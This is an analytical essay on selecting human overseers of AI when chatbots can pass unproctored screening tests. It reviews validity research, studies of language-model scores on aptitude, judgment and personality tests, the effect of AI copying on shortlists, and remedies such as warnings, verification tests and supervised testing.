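# Selecting human overseers when AI can pass the tests meant to screen them

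## What screening tests do, and how AI breaks them

Overseers of AI are people whose job is to evaluate, monitor, review or set rules for AI systems, and who have some power to act on what they find. Employers hire them largely for their judgment, meaning their ability to reach sound conclusions when no rule or reference settles the matter, and to know when they are unsure. Organizations have long screened applicants for such work with online tests, take-home tasks and writing samples. The strongest AI models now match or beat most applicants on many of these exercises, and a candidate at home can consult one in seconds, so a good score is now weaker evidence about the candidate.

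### The jobs and the demand for them

The work varies a good deal by post. An evaluator of models might write a scenario in which a model could hide a failed test from its user, run it several hundred times, and decide whether the bad runs reflect the model or a fault in the scenario. A reviewer reads a change that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) has made to a payments system, and approves it or sends it back. A grader compares two AI answers to a question about drug doses and marks the better one, and the developer may then train the next model on that mark. An auditor asks for the test records behind a company's claim that its safeguards block requests for help with weapons, and checks whether the records support it. A policy analyst turns a technical paper into a two-page briefing for a legislator.

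None of these tasks has an answer key, and experience is a poor guide to who can do them because so few people have any. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, interviewed more than ten hiring managers in the field for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently, and relatively few candidates could claim five years of direct experience. Employers in that position look for a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, and they have to test candidates whose record is thin.

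Several deadlines will soon add to the demand. In December 2026 the White House met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. After the meeting, Reuters reported that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The accord carries no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Illinois has gone further with a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law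 firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

### From answers to a hiring decision

A screening test supports a hiring decision through a chain of inferences. A scoring rule turns the candidate's answers into a number. The employer treats the number as evidence of some attribute, such as the ability to reason from a written passage, and expects people with more of that attribute to do the job better. Psychologists call this attribute the construct. A test can measure its construct well and still be useless for hiring if the construct has little to do with the work.

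How much the employer gains depends on two numbers. Criterion-related validity is the correlation between test scores and later job performance. The "criterion" is whatever measure of performance the researchers have, most often a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly. The selection ratio is the share of applicants the employer hires or passes to the next stage.

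Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer passes the 100 with the best test scores, a selection ratio of .10. If scores follow a bell curve, those 100 score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. Multiplying this by the test's validity gives their expected performance. With a validity of .22, it is 0.22 × 1.755, or about 0.39 standard deviations above the applicant average, near the 65th percentile of applicants. With a validity of .42, it is 0.74, near the 77th percentile. If the employer has to pass half of the applicants, the gain at a validity of .22 shrinks to 0.18. A validity of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in performance between people, so the test is a weak basis for judging any one applicant, but using it across a large pool still raises the average performance of those selected.

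### How well the common methods predict

For more than two decades the standard source for such figures was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the validity of cognitive ability tests (tests of general reasoning, of the kind that yields an IQ score) at .51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, went back over the evidence and concluded that most methods predict performance considerably less well than the field had thought. Their follow-up for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, sets the old and new estimates side by side. A selection:

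| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample (the candidate does a piece of the job) | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Situational judgment test (choosing responses to a workplace problem) | none | .26 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
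| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 |

All of these are "corrected" validities, and the corrections explain most of the fall. Raw correlations come out too low for two reasons. The first is that supervisors' ratings are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. The second is range restriction. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them on the test, their scores bunch together at the top, and the correlation within that narrow band is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers have a sound formula for correcting this, but in 2022 Sackett and colleagues challenged how it had been used. Some validity studies test applicants and wait to see how the hires perform, and in these the narrowing can be severe. About 80% of studies instead test current employees, most of whom got their jobs by other routes, so their scores have hardly narrowed. Earlier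 researchers applied the large correction that suits studies of applicants to all studies.

The figure for cognitive ability has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation with job performance was .16, or .22 after correction. Changes in the work may explain part of the difference from the older numbers. The data behind the 1998 figure were at least 50 years old and came mostly from manufacturing, where performance meant the quantity and quality of output. Employers now also count teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning ability. Sackett and colleagues report this as a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

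*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, a reply to the 2023 paper, argues that ability matters more than the low figures suggest, because those figures rely on supervisors' ratings. Ability tests predict performance much better when it is measured with a simulation of the work. In Project A, a large US Army study of the 1980s, general mental ability correlated .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, and .65 with soldiers' measured proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, also defend the tests for hiring and admissions. The dispute matters more for overseers than for most workers. A code reviewer needs to be proficient at finding flaws, and a manager's rating may measure that proficiency badly because the manager often never hears about the flaws the reviewer missed.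 For such jobs, the .22 correlation probably underestimates how well ability tests predict performance.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure for structured interviews, the best method in the table, as .42 plus or minus .24, a range that covers the middle 80% of the estimated validities. Careful design presumably accounts for some of this variation. Combining methods also helps. A composite of six common predictors reaches a validity of .61 and loses only .05 without the ability test.

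Ability tests nonetheless stay in use because they are cheap and ready-made, and nobody can give a structured interview to several thousand applicants. The usual compromise is to start with an automated test that people take at home unsupervised (an unproctored test), and save the expensive methods for those who pass. Before chatbots, this seemed safe enough. Scores on unsupervised ability tests were slightly higher than on supervised ones, but studies found little cheating and little loss of validity.

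### The link that AI breaks

AI weakens the inference from a test score to a candidate's ability, because the answers may no longer be the candidate's own. People who reason well presumably still make better reviewers than people who reason badly.

Ability tests used to be harder to cheat on than personality questionnaires. Anyone can shade how they describe themselves on a questionnaire, but an ability test requires a demonstration, so a cheat needed a friend who was clever, available and willing. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) argued in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* that a chatbot with high scores would remove this barrier, and they set out to measure how well chatbots scored.

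The researchers used two commercial tests that employers give mainly to recent graduates. The verbal test has 24 items, each with a passage and a statement that the candidate must judge true, false or impossible to tell. In the sample item, the passage divides employees into team members, team leaders and managers, and says which members and managers have a mentor or a mentee. The candidate cannot tell whether every employee is a mentor, a mentee or both, because the passage doesn't give this information for team leaders. The quantitative test has 20 number series, each with a gap to fill. In a similar series, 3, 4, 8, 10, 13, the missing last number is 16 because two series alternate, one rising by five and the other by six. In late 2023, the researchers gave both tests to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using six styles of prompt. They compared the results with those of 38,896 real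 applicants on the verbal test and 9,253 on the quantitative test.

GPT-4 scored at about the 95th percentile on the verbal test and the 12th on the quantitative test. GPT-3.5, the free model at the time, scored at the 45th and the 5th. Skill in prompting hardly mattered with GPT-4, which still reached the 91st percentile on verbal items with the most minimal prompt, little more than the question itself. Nothing helped much on the number series. The two models averaged only the 29th percentile even when the researchers offered multiple-choice answers and moved every gap to the end.

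A small share of applicants copying answers from an AI can take more than half the places on a shortlist. Suppose that 100 of the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants for 100 places are copiers, who submit the AI's answer without adding anything. They are of average ability, but the AI puts each of them at the 95th percentile of honest scores. Only 45 of the 900 honest applicants do better, so copiers fill the other 55 places. At a validity of .22, the expected performance of the shortlist drops from 0.39 standard deviations above the applicant average to about 0.20. An honest candidate at the 92nd percentile, who would have been shortlisted before, is now rejected. The one-in-ten share of copiers is only an illustration, and Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, found almost no change in real applicants' average scores after the chatbot's release.

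For about a year, employers seemed able to rely on number problems, because AI models scored worse on them than on verbal ones. Hickman and colleagues speculated that models of this type might be close to their limit. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it had trained specifically to solve problems and which works through a question at length before answering. Hickman tested o1 on commercial assessments of the same kind, and Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over*, an account of the follow-up study from 2025, reports that quantitative tests no longer offered protection. Hickman concluded that few if any unsupervised tests would remain safe. The models in both studies are now two or more years old, and their successors are far stronger.

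Picture-based tests were the next candidate for screening out AI, but they have become less reliable as models have improved. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 an adapted version of the Wechsler scale, the most widely used intelligence test. The models scored above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but nearly all scored below the 1st on visual puzzles. The researchers then built harder tests and followed successive generations of models. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times higher for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Progress on pictures was slower. Models came close to mastering algebra problems written in words, but improved more slowly on the same problems drawn as balanced scales.

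Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, found a similar gap on Germany's aptitude test for medical school. Models answered 72.5% of text items and 55.8% of visual items correctly, where guessing would yield 20%. The study probably understates how well a determined applicant could score using AI, because it used the default web versions of October 2025 and told the models to return a single letter with no explanation. Employers who rely on visual items today are relying on a weakness that was last measured in older models and has been shrinking. Overseers also read mostly text and code, so a purely visual test would measure skills somewhat removed from the job.

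### Tests of judgment and personality

Going by their name, situational judgment tests are closer to what overseers need. Doctors in the United Kingdom take one when they apply for specialist training, and in some specialties offers are based solely on the assessment that includes it. In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave the official practice paper to six free chatbots in April 2026. The chatbots earned 66% of the marks on average. They scored 80% when picking the three best actions from a list and 57% when ranking all the actions from best to worst.

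The ranking result is weak evidence that judgment still separates people from machines. The study gave marks only for exact positions, whereas the real examination gives partial credit for near misses. The health service also publishes no candidate scores for the practice paper, so nobody can say whether 57% is worse than a typical doctor's score. The models' score could also be too high, because the paper and its answers have been online since 2023 and may have been in their training data. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that did compare a model with people, in which GPT-4 reached the 92nd percentile of applicants on a judgment test for American medical schools. That test asks candidates to rate each response separately, so format seems to matter a great deal. Ranking items might give an employer some protection, but it is unknown how much they would give against the best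 paid-for models.

Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, do report outright failure. They gave 12 models a personality questionnaire that technology companies use in hiring software engineers, and concluded that all 12 had failed. The questionnaire doesn't measure ability, and "failure" meant distance from the company's preferred answers on a nine-point scale of agreement. Eleven of the models were off by more than two points on a typical item, and most gave answers that correlated with the preferred ones at between .3 and .5. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came closest, with a correlation of .78.

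The models failed because they described an ideal worker in general and agreed with nearly everything flattering. The company wanted a narrower profile, with full marks for keeping promises and punctuality but only 3 out of 9 for "I long for success", 3 for liking abstract thinking and 4 for curiosity. A key that cannot be guessed from common sense will mark down honest applicants as well as chatbots. It is also not obvious that anyone should want an auditor who scores low on curiosity. The protection is fragile too. Fu and Shi tried one questionnaire, with one attempt per model, and they printed the items with the answers, so a candidate can now paste both into a chatbot. Hickman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models produced desirable personality scores when prompted to.

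Employers who still want to know what a candidate can do can respond in five broad ways. They can keep their unsupervised tests and manage the cheating, for instance by retesting those who pass under supervision. They can watch candidates work without AI, at a test site, over video or in the office. They can look for problems that current models fail, as Anthropic did after its Claude models beat the company's take-home test for engineers. They can allow AI and try to measure what the person adds to it. Or they can give candidates AI-generated work that contains known errors and see who catches them.

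## Keeping unsupervised tests and managing the cheating

The cheapest response is to keep the unproctored test and manage the cheating. The test needs no room, travel or invigilator, and applicants can take it the evening they see the advertisement. A test that people can take anywhere also brings in more applicants, so the employer can be choosier. Glaze (2009) points to this advantage in *The Magnitude and Extent of Malfeasance on Unproctored Internet–Based Tests*, and it may matter more than the savings.

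The gain from a larger pool can be substantial. Suppose an employer has 50 places at the next stage and could test 200 people at a test site or 1,000 online. The best 50 score on average 1.27 standard deviations above the applicant mean if chosen from 200, and 2.06 if chosen from 1,000. With a test validity of .22, their expected job performance rises from 0.28 to 0.45 standard deviations above the applicant average. To do as well with only 200 people, the employer would need a supervised test with a validity of about .36, which is higher than Sackett and colleagues estimate for ability tests or work samples. The calculation assumes that the extra 800 applicants are as good as the first 200 and that nobody cheats.

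The wide reach of unsupervised tests is even more valuable in a field like AI oversight, where few people have direct experience and a promising candidate could live anywhere. When online testing spread in the 2000s, several researchers suspected that cheating would make unsupervised ability tests unviable, but later evidence was mostly reassuring.

### What studies found before chatbots

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020), which pooled 49 studies with 100,434 people and found that scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision, enough to move an average test taker from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to look up online. The studies appeared between 2001 and 2017 and came mostly from education and research,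 so the findings apply better to students using search engines than to applicants using chatbots.

A small gap in averages doesn't guarantee that the same people score highest in both settings. In a 2018 version of the paper, Steger and colleagues also reported a correlation of .58 between people's scores in the two settings, based on only five of the studies, with 1,280 people. Two supervised sittings wouldn't agree perfectly either. A meta-analysis that Glaze cites found a correlation of .82 between first and second attempts at an ability test. The .58 correlation therefore suggests that rankings change well beyond what chance would produce, but with five studies the margin of error runs from .38 to .78, and the top of that range is close to .82.

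Studies of real hiring found less evidence of cheating. *Dealing with the threats inherent in unproctored Internet testing of cognitive ability* (Lievens and Burke, 2011) examined a large testing program that retested applicants under supervision, and found a negligible drop in scores. A later review, *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025), reports that the program had about 3,500 applicants, of whom 0.3 to 2.2% had suspicious scores. In a smaller Dutch study it covers, the share was 5 to 12%. *Two-step testing in employee selection* (Nye, Do and colleagues, 2008) retested 856 applicants from nine European countries on perceptual speed and found that scores rose under supervision, the opposite of what cheating would produce.

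In a more recent comparison, 537 candidates for the Norwegian armed forces took one set of ability tests at home and two under supervision. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) found that the home scores agreed with the supervised ones about as well as the supervised ones agreed with each other. Fewer than 1% of candidates did suspiciously well at home, while 5% reported technical problems during the home test.

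Glaze tried another approach in a thesis that also led to a journal article with Winfred Arthur as first author. He wrote to 9,426 people who had taken an online ability test at least a year earlier, most of them as job applicants, and asked them to retake it for research. Anyone who had cheated to get a job would have little reason to cheat again, so their score should fall. Among the 296 who agreed, the average score rose by 0.39 standard deviations, which looks like a practice effect. Only 7.77% dropped by more than measurement error would explain. Glaze treats this as an upper limit on cheating, since some of those people may not have tried the second time. This estimate is weak because only about 3% of those invited took part, and former cheats were probably the least likely to volunteer.

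Most of these findings depended on conditions that chatbots have changed. Glaze's test allowed 20 minutes for 120 questions, and people attempted 73 on average, or one every 16 seconds. That left no time for a dictionary or a phone call, but a candidate can now photograph a screen of questions and have the answers almost at once. Many of the other tests measured reasoning, which a search engine could not do for the candidate. Scherrer and colleagues point out that a language model can solve a verbal reasoning problem that appears nowhere online, so the old distinction between searchable and unsearchable questions does not account for what models can do. Deterrence may also have reduced cheating. The program that Lievens and Burke studied used verification testing partly to encourage honesty, so its low rate of cheating is better evidence for testing with a check than for testing without one.

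### Applicants' scores since ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from Dabdoub and Pool, who compared large archives of real applicants' scores on two ability tests and a personality test from before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Average scores barely changed. The changes were statistically significant, as is usual in very large samples, but some averages rose and others fell.

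How reassuring this is depends on how recent the scores are. The results of Hickman and colleagues imply that in 2023, a candidate who copied a chatbot's answers to number series would have done worse than most honest applicants. If much of the archive dates from then, copying would have raised some scores and lowered others. The study would then describe that period fairly well but be a poor guide to applicants who have today's models.

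Researchers can also ask applicants whether they used AI. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, surveyed 5,675 people who took a standard pre-hire assessment in the third quarter of 2024. Fewer than 3% said they had used generative AI, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with tools such as search engines. Reported use was higher among 3,356 applicants a year later, and HR Reporter's *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* puts the 2025 figure at over 23%. If that figure includes people who combined AI with other tools, it should be compared with the 19% and the rise is modest; otherwise, reported use grew about eightfold in a year. The true rates are probably higher in both years, because people who want a job have a reason not to admit using AI.

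Robie and colleagues found no systematic link between AI use and applicants' scores for job fit, possibly because applicants used AI sparingly. Applicants mostly said they used it for hard questions or confusing instructions, so most of their answers may still have been their own.

The strongest evidence that people now cheat on unsupervised tests comes from education. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges, which some students take at a campus test center and others at home. It compared word problems, which students can paste whole into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% for students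 at home and fell by 25% for those at test centers. For a question that half of students used to get right, that would mean about 65% at home and 43% at test centers.

Students at home also finished word problems about 12% faster than before, relative to graph problems, while relative speed at the test centers did not change. Rismanchian and colleagues infer that students were using AI during the home test, and that those at the test centers did worse because they had relied on AI while studying. They did not observe AI use directly, and the 85% figure is based on only 3,223 answers. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would raise scores at home and lower them under supervision on the same type of question.

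This study used a college placement test rather than a job application, and the people taking it are younger than most applicants. But it compares supervised and unsupervised students, which gives it an advantage over both an archive of averages and a survey. Rismanchian and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the surveys, citing earlier work on 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. The newest data in any of these studies are from the end of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

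### Why a flat average can hide a bad shortlist

Employers could have a serious cheating problem even if average scores have not changed since 2022. Copying raises the average by the share of applicants who copy multiplied by the average number of points they gain. Its effect on the shortlist depends on the number of copiers relative to the number of places, and on whether the AI's score is above the cut-off.

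Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 30 of them submit a model's answers, which score at the 98th percentile of honest applicants. Assume the copiers are of average ability and an honest applicant's score equals their ability. Copying raises each copier's score by about 2.05 standard deviations, so the average for the whole pool rises by 0.06. Only 19 or 20 of the 970 honest applicants score above the 98th percentile, so about 30 of the 50 people who advance are copiers. The mean ability of those who advance is about 0.96 standard deviations above the applicant average, compared with about 2.06 without copying. The employer would have done better choosing from the 200 people at the test site, where the best 50 averaged 1.27.

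The outcome is very sensitive to how well the AI scores. The next table changes only that assumption. Where copiers tie for the last places, they get the places left over by honest applicants who scored higher.

| AI's score, as a percentile of honest applicants | Copiers among the 50 who advance | Mean ability of the 50 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 98th | 30 | 0.96 |
| 97th | 21 | 1.32 |
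| 96th | 11 | 1.67 |
| 95th | 1 or 2 | 2.00 |
| 94th | 0 | 2.05 |

In every row, the average score of the whole pool rises by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, so someone looking only at averages would reasonably call the change negligible in both the harmless case and the ruinous one. The damage also appears suddenly as models improve. A test can seem safe for years while the AI scores at the 90th percentile, then fail within one or two model releases.

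The other assumptions matter less. If the copiers' ability is one standard deviation above average, the shortlist's mean rises from 0.96 to 1.56, and the pool's average rises by only 0.03. Real scores are noisy measures of ability, which shrinks the 2.06 and the 0.96 by the same proportion.

An employer with old records can compare the number of very high scores before and after 2022, which is more revealing than comparing averages. In the example, the number of people at or above the 98th percentile rises from 20 to about 49. The comparison would expose copying on this scale unless applicants deliberately get a few answers wrong. Dabdoub and Pool's archives would be a good place to try it.

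Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, make a related but less gloomy point. They compare AI to a test coach and argue that it can affect average scores and validity differently, and that some of its effects could benefit both applicants and employers. If every applicant got the same small boost from AI, the average would rise but the ranking would not change. The trouble in the example comes from unequal use, where 3% of applicants gain two standard deviations and the rest gain nothing.

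### Larger applicant pools

Richard Landers and Paul Sackett proposed in 2012 that employers could offset cheating by testing more people. They simulated applicant pools in which some people cheat, and increased the number of applicants while keeping the number of hires the same. NeoAcademic's *Even If Job Applicants Cheat, Online Testing May Still Increase Job Performance* gives some of the results. With no cheating and the original pool, the people hired performed 0.24 standard deviations better than people hired without the test. With 10% of applicants cheating and twice as many applicants, the gain rose to 0.32. With 50% cheating, the gain fell to roughly 0.13 even with the doubled pool, about 46% below the original 0.24. In some conditions, hiring by test score gave worse results than hiring at random.

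An employer can do worse than choosing at random if weaker applicants are the ones who cheat. Fradera (2013), in *Do test cheats matter if you test enough people?*, explains that the simulations varied the tendency for low scorers to cheat, from none to strong, and set the benefit of cheating at half a standard deviation or a full one. When cheating brought the smaller benefit and was only weakly linked to ability, doubling the pool kept the gain at 0.24 even with 70% of applicants cheating.

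Those assumptions suited applicants who cheated by looking things up or getting some help from a friend. An applicant who copies all of an AI's answers gets the AI's score, whatever they would have scored on their own. In the example above, this raised an average applicant's score by two standard deviations and would raise a weak applicant's by three.

A larger pool then helps only if honest applicants can outscore the AI. Doubling the pool in the example to 2,000 gives 60 copiers competing for the same 50 places. If the AI scores at the 98th percentile, about 39 honest applicants do better, so only 11 copiers advance and the shortlist's mean ability recovers from 0.96 to about 1.9. If the AI outscores everyone, the larger pool makes the shortlist worse, because copiers take all 50 places and mean ability drops to zero, the level of an applicant picked at random. The most capable current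 models probably outscore every honest applicant on many text-based tests.

Fradera raises two further objections, which apply even when the simulation favors the employer. First, a larger pool protects the average quality of those selected, but honest candidates can still lose places to cheats. Second, a larger pool means a higher cut-off. The usual advice is to pass at least 60% of candidates on any single test unless the employer has its own evidence that the test predicts performance, partly because a high cut-off can exclude more minority applicants.

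### Warnings and detection

Warning applicants against using AI costs employers almost nothing. In 2024, Robie and colleagues tried three warnings. One said the employer prohibited AI and might review the answers, another appealed to fairness, and the third explained that honest answers would lead to a better job match. All three reduced reported AI use. The review warning seemed to work slightly better, though the evidence for that was limited. In 2025, the researchers tested only the review warning. According to HR Reporter, it reduced reported use from over 23% to about 10%, and applicants did not think it made the process less fair.

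Part of that drop may come from fewer people admitting to AI use, because someone who has just read that the employer forbids AI has more reason to deny using it. If the warning does halve copying, it is still worth having. Cutting the number of copiers from 30 to 15 in the 1,000-applicant example raises the mean ability of those who advance to 1.54, which recovers about half of the loss.

The people who stop using AI are presumably the more scrupulous ones, or those who hadn't realized it was against the rules. Those who continue have read an explicit rule and broken it. Willingness to do that is a problem in an auditor or reviewer, because their employer depends on them to report honestly what they checked.

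Employers need ways to detect candidates who ignore the warning and cheat. One clue is unusual speed. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, describes candidates returning exercises in under 10 minutes when they normally take 25 to 30. Employers can also lock the browser or analyze keystrokes, two of the measures that Glaze lists. But candidates can get around a browser lock by using a phone, and those who know they are being timed can wait before submitting.

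The larger problem with such clues is that they also catch innocent people. Suppose a detector flags 80% of copiers and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. If it is run on all 1,000 people in the example, it flags 24 copiers and about 48 honest applicants, so about two in three of those flagged are honest. If it is run only on the 50 who advance, it flags the same 24 copiers and, on average, one honest person. Even in this smaller group, honest people may be fast because they are good, and a detector based on speed would single them out. Robie and colleagues also advise against aggressive enforcement, because some applicants use AI for fairly harmless purposes such as understanding the instructions. A suspicious result is therefore a better reason to retest someone than to reject them.

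### Verification tests

A verification test is a second, supervised test that checks an earlier unsupervised score. The International Test Commission, which publishes testing guidelines, recommends giving one to people who have taken an unsupervised test and warning them that it is coming. In a 2015 global survey, only 18.3% of responding organizations used verification tests, while 59.3% set strict time limits and 40% gave warnings.

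The employer has to decide how large a drop between the two scores is suspicious. Jing Guo and Fritz Drasgow proposed a simple rule in 2010, which divides the drop by its margin of error:

Z = (unsupervised score − supervised score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, meaning how far each is likely to differ from the person's true level by chance. An honest candidate would get a Z above 2.32 only about once in 100 times. A short second test has a large standard error, so a score must drop further to raise suspicion, and more people whose cheating raised their scores only a little go undetected.

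Aguado, Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications*, applied a version of this rule to real hiring. A Spanish company gave 3,486 candidates an online English grammar test at home in 2012 and 2013, then retested 954 of the successful ones with ten supervised questions. The rule flagged 132 of those retested (13.84%). They had averaged 1.81 on the ability scale in the home test, compared with 1.21 for the candidates who were not flagged. After 20 further supervised questions, their average was 0.32. The suspected cheats were therefore concentrated at the top of the home-test ranking, as in the 1,000-applicant example.

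Response times supported the classification. Flagged candidates took 5.78 seconds longer per supervised question than their home scores predicted, but about as long as expected for people at their lower, supervised level. The longer retest cleared only 3.79% of them. The rate of cheating may be unusually high, because nobody had told the candidates that a second test might follow. Aguado and colleagues also suspect that applicants in Spain feel freer to cheat on an English test when they don't expect to need English in the job.

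In simulations the researchers ran before using the rule, it caught 54% of candidates of average ability who gained one standard deviation by cheating, and 85% of those who gained two. It missed most weak candidates with small gains. These results are fairly encouraging for detecting cheating with AI, because copying a strong model produces the large gains that the rule detects best. The rule is less useful against someone who uses AI on only a few of the hardest questions.

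In the 1,000-applicant example, an 85% detection rate would catch about 26 of the 30 copiers. But most of the 30 honest applicants whom the copiers displaced would still be missing, because the employer never invited them to the second test. The employer can fix this by inviting more people than there are places. If it invites the 80 applicants with the highest home scores, they will include the 30 copiers and the 50 highest-scoring honest applicants. After the employer removes the copiers it catches and fills the 50 places in order of home score, the mean ability of those selected is about 1.9, close to the 2.06 it would be if nobody had cheated. This takes 80 supervised tests, compared with 1,000 if every applicant took one.

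Honest people fail verification tests too. Anyone picked for a very high score probably had some luck the first time, so their second score will tend to be lower. Nerves can lower it further, while practice tends to raise it. Aguado and colleagues think the verification rule may be too weak a basis for rejecting someone outright, and they suggest a full supervised test where the employer can't tolerate the errors. A full retest also removes the need to prove cheating, because the employer can ignore the home score from then on and rank people on the supervised one.

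Confirmation tests can be kept short, which limits their cost. Makransky and Glas (2011), in *Unproctored Internet test verification*, designed one that adapts to the candidate and stops once it has enough evidence. In simulations, it was almost four times shorter and caught cheats just as well. They also found that cheating can seriously damage the validity of a selection procedure, and that a confirmation test can restore it.

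The number of retests grows with the number of copiers. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants copy a model that outscores nearly everyone, the employer has to invite about 350 people to reach the 50 best honest applicants, which is seven supervised tests for every place. The employer won't know the number of copiers in advance, so it has to work down the list until enough people pass. This still saves about two-thirds of the cost of supervising everyone, but the home test mainly turns away honest applicants with middling scores, while copiers who would have scored lower without the model are invited to the supervised test. The hiring decision depends almost entirely on the supervised test and on whether the employer can keep AI out of it.

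## Watching candidates work without AI

Employers can keep AI out most reliably when they supervise the test in a room they control. A candidate with no phone and an offline computer has to answer alone, so the test stays useful however strong the models become, unlike one taken at home.

Scores in a difficult economics course at Brown University fell sharply when students took an exam under supervision. Roberto Serrano, who teaches the course, switched to take-home exams for spring 2026 after a shooting on campus. Austin (2026), in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, reports that the midterm average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, and that 40 students had perfect scores. Serrano then moved the final into a classroom and told students that the midterm would count only if its results resembled those of the final. Eighteen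 students dropped the course and nine more missed the final. Of these 27 students, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Those who took the final averaged 48. The final was a different exam, and students who had relied on AI had presumably learned less, so copying may not explain the whole drop. Serrano has since banned take-home exams, according to The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026).

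The enrollment figures may matter more to an employer. The class normally has no more than 30 students, but 86 signed up for the term with take-home exams. Some may have wanted to avoid sitting in an exam hall after the shooting. But if an unsupervised format attracts people who plan to copy, employers who use home tests to get more applicants will also get more who copy.

### Supervised tests at home and on site

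The cheapest way to supervise candidates is remotely, with a proctor watching each one over video. The best field evidence on this comes from *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025), which covers hiring for 19 professional jobs at one US government organization between September 2019 and July 2022. The employer switched between remote and on-site assessment as pandemic restrictions changed, so candidates could not choose their setting. Everyone took an hour of tests covering job knowledge or verbal skills and situational judgment, wrote a memo in 45 minutes, and had a one-hour structured interview.

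| Assessment (scored from 1 to 7) | Remote average (902 candidates) | On-site average (891 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| Case exercise (the memo) | 5.17 | 5.12 |
| Structured interview | 5.54 | 5.38 |
| Share who passed overall | 67% | 62% |

The small gap on the cognitive tests disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between jobs, and the memo scores did not differ either. Only the interview scores remained higher for remote candidates. Candidates may have been more at ease at home, or interviewers may have been lenient with people on video; the study did not establish which. An employer should therefore interview everyone applying for a job in the same way.

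The memo probably reveals more about judgment than the other written exercises do. Candidates read a one-page description of several problems facing a new employee, then write their supervisor a plan of one or two pages. Two assessors independently score it on seven dimensions, including planning and problem solving. Memo scores correlated .50 with interview scores but only .29 with the cognitive tests, which suggests that the memo measures something the tests don't. The correlation with the interview may be higher partly because human assessors score both.

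Each remote candidate had their own proctor, who checked a driver's license, inspected the room over the camera, watched the shared screen and questioned the candidate about any glance away from it. The software also blocked other documents and browser windows. Supervision took 1.75 hours of staff time per candidate, or 140 hours for the 80 people invited to a second test in the earlier example. A test site needs fewer supervisors, since one person can watch a whole room, but Campion and colleagues judge it more expensive overall because of office space and travel.

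The data end four months before ChatGPT's release, so they show only that supervision over video worked against the cheating methods of 2022. Campion and colleagues also did not check whether the scores predicted job performance in either setting.

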